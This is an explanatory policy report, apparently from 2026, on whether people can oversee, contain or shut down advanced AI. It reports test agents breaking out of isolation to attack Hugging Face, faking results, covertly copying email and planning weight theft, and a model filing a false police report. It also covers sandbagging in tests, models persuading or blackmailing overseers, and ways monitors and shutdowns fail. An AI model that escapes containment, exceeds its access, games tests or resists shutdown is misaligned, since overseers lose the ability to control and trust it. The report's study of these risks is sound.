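Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a less reliable source from a Turkish technology site, describes a delay of similar length. It mentions that an Anthropic model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police during a test and that the company noticed two months later, but it gives few details.

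Developers have since started to disclose more. In September, OpenAI described six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In November, it disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI admitting that it was uncertain about the cause. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

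These delays probably understate the problem, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found. But most of the known cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers remove some safeguards and tell agents to break into systems. Agents doing ordinary research might misbehave less often, though their misbehavior might also attract less attention.

### Engineering failures or misaligned agents

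Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and reveal little about existential risk. There is good evidence for the first claim. OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it uses for its public models, and concluded in its technical report that those protections would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could report failure and stop might have caused no trouble.

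John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warns in Anadolu's article that AI companies have an interest in making their systems sound powerful, and that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre of oversight. These incentives are a reason to be careful with OpenAI's interpretation of the attack. They cast less doubt on whether the attack happened, because Hugging Face detected it independently and outside researchers examined it.

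Engineering only partly explains why the agents kept going. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's analysis suggests that training had rewarded similar cheating. When OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found in early July, agents regained internet access within days. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

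If poor engineering was to blame, inspectors could check whether test computers are isolated and whether alerts reach the right people. That explanation would also weaken Ball's objection to standards, since security engineers have decades of experience isolating computers. If training made the agents willing to cheat, inspectors would also need to see how developers train their models. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, which is much more access than most developers offer.

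### The UN panel and the scientists' letter

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its remit excludes military AI. On 21 September 2026, it published its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face attack. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

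The panel partly agrees with LeCun. It thinks the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its deeper concern is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but the panel refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

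The brief's best argument for international oversight is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Anthropic's review, which began only after OpenAI's disclosure, supports this. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one company can spread across borders. It offers practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options but does not recommend a particular institution. Guterres went further and called for a new international body to set standards, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*.

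The UN's expert panel had to base its account of the attack on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed and on METR's investigation. If the two companies had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had very little to report.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked in an open letter for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of security incidents. The signatories want developers to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually make the reports public, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Until better methods exist, they want developers to keep such models on computers disconnected from outside networks. LeCun did not sign. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested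 a "technology stability board" with broader responsibilities, including the testing and release of models.

A duty to report every failure could have made a difference in 2026, because it would have covered the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the reporting deadline had begun only when the company understood the full significance of the incident, it would not have started until 20 July. Even under the stricter rule, the team would have had to recognise the access as a containment failure and pass the information on, and it did not reach the people inside OpenAI who needed it.

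However, the proposed body would lack most of the powers an inspector would need to catch self-improvement, because the letter concerns containment. A developer could disconnect its models from the internet, report every incident and still let thousands of automated researchers improve the next model inside a sealed data centre.

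## Whether a less capable overseer can constrain a more capable system

Even inspectors who can read every log have to recognise signs of trouble in what they read. In June 2026, OpenAI staff looked into an alert about their agents, which were far from superintelligent, and let the test continue. Sceptics argue that inspectors could not overcome this difficulty with a superintelligence, however much access and legal power they had.

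### The sceptical argument

An overseer has to block every way a system could do serious harm, but people usually block only the ways they have thought of. Finding solutions that people miss is a large part of what makes a system more capable, so a more capable system can find other ways to do harm, and it needs only one that works.

Sceptics argue that people can expect to lose control of a more capable system without knowing exactly how. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares a conflict with a more intelligent system to a chess game between a novice and a grandmaster. The novice can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make, since anyone who could predict those moves would play as well as the grandmaster. Because the argument doesn't specify how people would lose control, it is hard to test in advance.

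In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined the obvious countermeasures, such as isolating the system, rewarding it for good behaviour, running it on weak hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises some of his doubts. Complete isolation would sacrifice most of the system's benefits, and even a narrow channel of communication could be dangerous. A system that works for rewards may not trust people to deliver them. Bostrom also warned that good behaviour in tests proves little, because a system with its own goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them openly.

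In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects arguments from several fields to support the view that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so nobody should build one. *The Problem*, an essay with a similar outlook, calls on governments to halt development.

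The argument's weakest step is the inference that an overseer can't constrain a system because it can't foresee everything the system might do. A prison governor doesn't have to foresee every escape plan, because a thick wall stops any plan that involves going through it, including plans nobody has thought of. Much of the dispute is about whether people could build a comparable barrier around a superintelligence.

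### A proof that no test can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove the sceptical argument as a theorem, and published a later version of their paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

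Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a perfect harm checker exists. For any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful if T stops.
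4. The new program causes harm if T stops. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. The result reveals whether T stops on I.
6. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that to be impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, with the state of the world as its input. Judging what it will do would be at least as hard as judging what arbitrary programs will do, so they conclude that containment is impossible to compute. They add that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do, and they count whether a program is superintelligent among those questions.

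### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it applies to ordinary software too. A laptop can also run any program, given enough memory, and no general procedure can tell which programs would make it do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use smartphones every day without a guarantee of safety. They doubt that a superintelligence would be equally safe in practice, but the reason has to come from the argument about capability, since their theorem applies to both.

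The theorem also concerns all programs at once. People can often settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, though sometimes with great effort. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. In 1989, researchers found a candidate with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were still about 40 programs of that size that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Settling the question took 35 years, even though these programs are far simpler than any AI system.

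Real computers also have limited memory, whereas Turing's proof allows an unlimited amount. A program with limited memory and a fixed input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. An overseer could in principle wait to see which happens, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

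The largest gap in the argument is its definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops a system whenever it would do harm and *allows it to run otherwise*. An overseer who refuses every program fails that test but keeps everyone safe. A more practical overseer could approve only programs that have been shown to be safe, and would never need to know whether program T stops. It could refuse the new program in the proof simply because that program contains an instruction to harm people. The refusal would be unnecessary if T runs forever, but it would hurt nobody.

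An overseer this cautious would also refuse many useful systems. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They think a system has to be much less restricted to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a serious objection to supervising a useful superintelligence but a weak one to prohibiting it, since prohibiting it already means giving up those benefits.

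### The capability gap in numbers

Chess players measure differences in skill with Elo ratings. If an overseer has a lower rating than the system, the overseer's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400)). With a gap of 400 points, this is about 9%.

| Overseer's rating below the system's | Overseer's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
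| 800 points | 1% |
| 1,200 points | 0.1% |

Even a stronger overseer may eventually lose if a single failure is enough. An overseer rated 400 points above the system would win 91% of contests but have only a 39% chance of winning ten in a row. With an 800-point advantage, it would have a 91% chance of winning ten in a row but only a 37% chance of winning 100 in a row.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this formula to AI systems overseeing other AI systems. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it. They rated each model's skill in both roles and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gives the better answer. They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system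 rated 400 points higher in general ability than the overseer.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |
| Finding deliberate flaws in computer code | 10.0% |
| Finding the hidden opponent in a group game | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |

In debate, a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time, so its much higher result is not directly comparable with the others. Success generally fell as the capability gap grew.

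These estimates already include the benefit of overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Some AI companies hope to control superintelligence this way. Whether it works depends on which side the task favours when overseer and system are equally capable. If it favours neither, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps reduces the chance of success from 9% to 6%, because both steps have to succeed. If the task instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal ability, and the final system is 800 points more capable, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into four 200-point steps raises the chance that all of them succeed to 33%, which is still far too low to be safe.

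Extra general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent in three of the four games, the exception being the code game, where it helped the opponent more. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend choosing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer most.

Their percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The games were simple, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to and only pretended to escape. Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like rather than intelligence. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results of longer chains, in which errors at one step might cause errors at the next. The experiments support the sceptics' claim that oversight usually gets harder as the capability gap widens, but they also show that the difficulty depends heavily on the task.

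Even a small risk of failure adds up over many systems. Suppose overseers have to assess new systems at regular intervals, the chance of failure is the same each time, and any failure is permanent. The chance that they are still in control falls to one half after six or seven systems if the risk is 10% per system, and after 69 if it is 1%. If a new system arrived every month, 69 systems would take a little under six years. A compulsory wait of three months between systems would extend that to about 17 years, provided the risk per system did not rise.

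### Games that the weaker side can win

Engels and colleagues first tested their method on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a ten-year-old who went first and knew this strategy would beat a superintelligence. The player reaches those totals by making each pair of turns add five, for example by adding two after the opponent adds three.

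Extra capability is useless in this game because the game has few possible moves and the opponent can't change the rules. Overseers don't have to give an AI system a fair game, although the comparison with a grandmaster assumes one. They control the system's chips and electricity, and they can choose what it is allowed to do or decide not to build it. A novice with similar powers over a chess game could remove the grandmaster's queen or refuse to play.

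A superintelligence on a sealed computer that could output only "yes" or "no" might be close to the counting game. Its overseers would still have to be careful about what they asked and how they used the answers. Each useful addition, such as internet access or permission to write code, gives the system more moves and makes it harder for overseers to know them all. The July 2026 attack showed that developers can be wrong about the rules even in a test they designed.

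The overseers' advantages also weaken as more people use a system. Every company that connects it to email, bank accounts or factory controls gives it new abilities, often without knowing what other companies have allowed. Control of the electricity still matters, but hospitals, banks and armies that depended on the system would resist a shutdown. If copies ran in many countries, no single operator could turn them all off. Once the system exists, people can still decide not to build its successor, but if AI already does most of the research, they may have to stop work that no person is directing.

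Persuasion could undermine all these advantages, because people write the rules and operate the switches. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, warn that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that a small group with great power would be an obvious target. Requiring approval from several people helps if the system can't influence all of them. The draft treaty's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve certain training runs might offer some protection, since the inspectors would work for different employers and have reasons to distrust each other.

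In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, overseers shouldn't rely on this limit, because human fraudsters already persuade people to hand over money and passwords, and an AI system with human-level skill could approach far more people at once.

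### Safety through proofs

A less capable overseer can often check an answer that it could not have found. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some patience, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can multiply them to check. Similarly, the number of possible mathematical proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard, but a simple program can check each step. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one such checker that is only 300 lines of code.

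One proposal is that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a valid proof that they meet agreed safety rules. AI systems could write both the program and the proof, but not the checker. Even an untrustworthy AI could do this work, because a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of something false. The proposal also avoids the problem in Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, because the checker rejects every program without a valid proof and so never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

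Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify easily. They would therefore use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI turn those algorithms into ordinary code that people can verify. They admit that this conversion may require an AI about as capable as people, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. In 2023, no AI could verify code fully automatically at the level their proposal needed. People had proved that the entire core of an operating system was correct, but only with enormous effort.

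Someone also has to define what "safe" means. Dalrymple and colleagues divide this kind of safety into a *world model*, which predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Engineers already do something similar to keep robots from colliding with things. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and because people disagree about what counts as harm.

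Many critics think the physical world is too complicated to model accurately enough for proofs about real machines. Yampolskiy's paper cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that such proofs also depend on current physics, which scientists may revise. A proof that a system will never send a message over a network does not cover physical effects that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps would hold with a probability of about 99.9%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the probability falls to about 37%. They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate understanding of the world, so an accurate model must be possible. They add that every other safety method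 depends on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

Their point about assumptions is convincing, but an accurate model inside an AI may not help overseers much if they can't read it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity. They suggest considering every way a person might plausibly react, without predicting which reaction will occur. That would make a guarantee more reliable but harder to obtain, since the AI's action would have to be safe in every case. The verifier also has a harder task than the system, because it has to rule out every harmful plan when the system needs only one that works.

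The alternative is to rely on testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient for powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also behave differently if it can tell that people are testing it.

International inspectors may find proofs more useful for protecting their own equipment than for guaranteeing that a superintelligence is harmless. A rule such as "this chip runs only approved programs" is much easier to express in mathematics than "this system harms nobody". Tegmark and Omohundro would give early priority to the chips that run advanced AI, along with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and note that controlling the chips could limit how fast AI advances. Proofs about chips would still depend on tamper-resistant hardware, which isn't yet ready for use between rival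 states.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their argument that the term "intelligence" confuses capability with power. A system may be capable of running a bank but has no power over one until somebody gives it access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working lives directing and controlling AI.

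*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better algorithm doesn't give the system a bank account or permission to operate a power station. For this reason, the guide argues, recursive self-improvement is unlikely to produce superintelligence, which it describes as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The guide also says that people can control AI without first making its goals match their own, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

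Their distinction is useful to overseers, because restricting a system's access is easier than understanding its reasoning. People also already control tools that far outperform them at particular tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became an important part of cyber defence. But those tools didn't choose their own targets or pursue goals their users hadn't set.

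Systems can also take power that nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that ordinary security would have closed the openings those agents used. But a more capable system would probably find openings that are harder to see, and some of the external limits on a system are computer defences of this kind.

People may also willingly give AI too much power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that the desire for profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up the adoption of AI. A company that checks every action of its AI may lose business to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to manage this pressure, so even if they are right about the technology, control still depends on people having the discipline to limit access. In 2025 they judged that AI was "nowhere close" to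 recursive self-improvement, but that was before Anthropic and OpenAI reported how much of their research AI was doing.

Kapoor and Narayanan are also sceptical of prevention. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, that rivals can match the best systems within months, and that a cheaper way to train models could defeat a policy based on restricting access. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software. This is good advice for dealing with people who misuse widely available AI models, but it is less convincing for the training of new frontier models, which still takes thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. Better computer security would also hinder an escaped AI, but nobody knows how much it would help against a superintelligence.

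### What remains possible for overseers

The sceptical argument is strongest against containment. Once many people use a superintelligence, or it can influence the people who guard it, overseers can't list everything it might do, and a single failure could be permanent. Containment might still work if the superintelligence didn't try to resist or people were lucky, but nobody currently has a method that would justify relying on it. The closest is a sealed machine with almost no output, which would remove most of the reasons for building a superintelligence.

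Supervision can still work while the capability gap is small and overseers can check the results that matter. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers of sufficiently risky systems to demonstrate that those systems are safe. Overseers could then refuse any system they didn't understand, but they would have to recognize when they didn't understand one. A system that deliberately did badly in tests would look less capable than it was, so overseers would have to stop development well before they expected to lose control. Such a large safety margin would be hard to defend if rivals kept developing their own systems.

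The argument barely applies to prevention, because inspectors looking for an illegal data centre are trying to outwit other people. A capability gap would arise only if the government or company under inspection used advanced AI to help hide its work. Inspectors could use AI too, but the side secretly breaking the limits might have the better system. Prevention is therefore easiest before anyone has AI much more capable than the inspectors' own, and nobody can yet reliably measure how close that point is.

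## Stopping a system that has already escaped

If prevention and supervision both fail, states may have to stop an AI system that nobody controls any more. They might not be able to outwit it, but it would still need machines and electricity, which people know how to switch off.

### What an escaped system would need

The leading open models fit on about 16 H100 chips, so one copy of a similar escaped system could keep running on hardware worth around $500,000. It would need electricity and a network connection, and money to pay for them unless it was using someone else's machines without permission. It would also need technicians to replace failed chips.

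Rapid self-improvement would take far more. The table uses the earlier example of a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

| H100s available | Time to train the model | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 years | $280,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 years | $18 million |
| 10,000 | 19 months | $175 million |
| 100,000 | 2 months | $1.75 billion |

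A system on 16 chips could still search slowly for better algorithms, but it could not train a large successor until better methods had greatly reduced the computation required. A system that was improving quickly would probably need a large site, and large sites are the easiest to find. A system that was only surviving would be harder to find, but states would have more time to look for it.

The dangerous exception is a system that escapes control without leaving its developer's machines. It would already have the chips, the power and a staff to maintain them. Its location would be known, so stopping it would depend mainly on whether the developer noticed and was willing to act.

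### How close systems are to sustaining themselves

Success rates on self-replication tests by the British government's AI Security Institute rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One set of tests, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting the model on new machines and keeping it running there. When the institute introduced RepliBench, the five models it tested succeeded at many tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

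The later improvement came in controlled, simplified environments, and the tests examine the parts of self-replication separately. A model that fails them probably can't replicate itself, but the UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model that passes them all can. If a system succeeded at each of the four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

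The trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to replicate. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about whether agents could keep themselves running after their developer cut them off, because the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test.

### Closing sites, accounts and networks

States have three fairly targeted ways to respond.

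| Response | What it would achieve | What it would damage | Countries that must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a data centre | Stops every copy running there | All other services at the site | Each country with an affected site |
| Cutting off cloud access | Takes away rented chips | Customers who lose access by mistake | Countries with authority over the cloud companies or their sites |
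| Isolating a network | Limits contact with the outside but leaves the system running | Everyone who relies on the connection | Each country with an affected network |

One country may be able to stop an escaped AI if every copy runs on its territory. If copies run in 20 countries, all 20 may have to act at about the same time. If each country has a 95% chance of acting on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is 36%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 82%.

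Even a single country may struggle to stop an escaped system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) examines what US officials could do about a moderately dangerous system on hardware they could identify. In the paper's example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The model then gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. The original developer doesn't control the machines, so it can't switch the model off.

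Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's power quickly enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the government's most realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. Cutting data centres off from the electricity grid would be an unreliable fallback, because they have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials might disregard legal obstacles in a national catastrophe, but they would be less likely to do so in a smaller emergency like this one, when acting early could do the most good.

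Companies could move faster if they wanted to. The book website's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that they are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and have already explained away tests in which AI systems planned to steal their own weights. OpenAI has since overhauled its response system. It wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These would remove the delay while managers decide what to do, but would work only on machines that OpenAI still controlled.

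A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill. Colgan and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Some proposed reporting deadlines are also slow. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes legislation that would allow seven days to report incidents to a federal department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones.

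### The extreme measures in RAND's study

Local shutdowns might not be enough if copies of a hostile system were running all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone at short notice in this case, assuming that the system is an imminent, catastrophic threat. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though Vermeer thinks these measures are probably critical to any wider strategy.

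**Nuclear electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the hardware the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

The pulse might not disable its main target. A windowless, metal-clad building reduces the field inside it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack could leave people without power while some of the AI's hardware survived. One country could in principle launch the attack alone, but it would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate unless they had been persuaded beforehand that the target was an AI. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success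 are extremely unlikely to all be met, and that less destructive measures would be better wherever authorities could identify specific targets.

**A global internet shutdown** would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together, but it would not delete any of them. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run power stations and waterworks. People would have to hunt for the copies without the internet.

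The number of countries involved depends on the method. Interfering with how networks direct traffic would require control of nearly all the companies that form the internet's backbone, most of which are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the central servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would involve 12 organisations in four countries, nine of them in the United States. Vermeer considers this more manageable but doubts it would do much to stop a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the networks would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between governments, and would probably only slow traffic.

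**AI tools could fight the escaped system.** One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the system needed. Another would find and delete copies of the system, and is the only one of these measures aimed directly at removing it. A single country could release such a tool, but the tool would have to enter computers in many other countries, whose governments might treat this as an attack.

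The tool could also get out of control. Restricting it would reduce that risk but might leave it too weak to defeat the escaped system. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it entire data centres while the escaped system could use only the machines it managed to get. Vermeer finds this approach more promising than the others, but still highly speculative.

None of the three measures is reliable, so Vermeer mainly emphasizes preventing such a crisis. The study is preliminary, and it assumes that the US government acts alone and without preparation, which excludes much of what an international body could contribute. Vermeer accepts that planning with other countries beforehand could create more options, including local and regional responses that do less damage. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence against improvising a response than against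 international cooperation.

### Christiano's argument about shutdown

A shutdown also needs people to agree that it is necessary. In the second of his Hinton Lectures, in November 2026, Christiano argued that a capable AI system could make this agreement hard to reach (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He reasoned that governments, companies and the public already have conflicting goals, so a system resisting control could find human allies. When a government took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a rogue AI or a government or company abusing AI.

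Dependence on AI would make an escaped system harder to stop. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that giving up these systems is risky when other companies and countries are still using them. A government might hesitate to switch off the AI that protects its networks if it expected a rival to keep using its own.

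In a podcast interview that month, Christiano said that humanity might struggle to recover from something like the Hugging Face attack if the agents were much more capable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this plausible but suspects that many people doubt that one incident could grow into a wider takeover. An AI that had gained control of its test might take its reward and stop, or people might notice in time. Christiano says the July agents lacked two important features of a takeover attempt: they did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

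But his argument about confusion doesn't depend on a superintelligence. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack, even though the agents weren't trying to turn people against each other. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they had to establish who or what was responsible before they could settle on an international response.

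Christiano calls for an immediate slowdown partly because he fears that AI could go from having moderate effects to being "superhuman" within a few months, and that "our brakes are not good enough" for that.

### Preparing before an escape

Governments can do some of the slow work in advance by agreeing what evidence justifies a shutdown, giving named officials the legal power to order one and practising the procedure. They would also need a way to contact one another without using the affected networks. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry the first warning, but somebody at each end would still need authority to act on it.

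Rehearsals could reveal practical failures, such as a backup generator that nobody on duty knows how to stop. They could also reduce the confusion Christiano describes. Governments that had practised together would be less likely to mistake a shutdown for an attack, and the public might be more likely to believe a warning that rival governments issued jointly.

Registering chips, as the draft treaty proposes, would help investigators find the hardware, which is the first practical problem. They could start with a list of sites, owners and emergency contacts instead of having to work out where a system might be running and who owns the machines. The following example uses invented times to show how much difference this could make.

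| Step | No preparation | Chips registered | Chips registered and legal powers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sites | 14 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Reach the operators | 3 days | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Obtain legal authority | 7 days | 7 days | 1 hour |
| Shut down and check | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 25 days | about 9 days | about 2 days |

In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes 11 days. If the escaped system still had enough chips to keep up that pace, its efficiency could double more than twice during the unprepared response, but less than once during either of the other two responses. The register saves the most time in this example, and once it is in place, the courts cause most of the remaining delay.

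Investigators would still need logs or monitoring equipment to identify which registered sites were affected. If they couldn't identify them, governments might have to switch off many unaffected data centres as a precaution, though a register would let them start with the largest. The register would not list smuggled chips or the small clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Investigators could take months to find a surviving copy of the AI on one of those clusters, although with so few chips it would probably improve slowly.

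## What weapons inspections have caught and missed

A register of AI chips would help in an emergency only if states had declared their chips honestly. International inspectors have checked similar declarations about nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, and supporters of AI oversight often cite their work. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General urged governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

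### How nuclear inspectors account for material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare these accounts with the state's reports, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*.

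The basic calculation is opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. The result should be zero, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Measurements are never perfect, so the agency concentrates on losses large enough to matter. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready.

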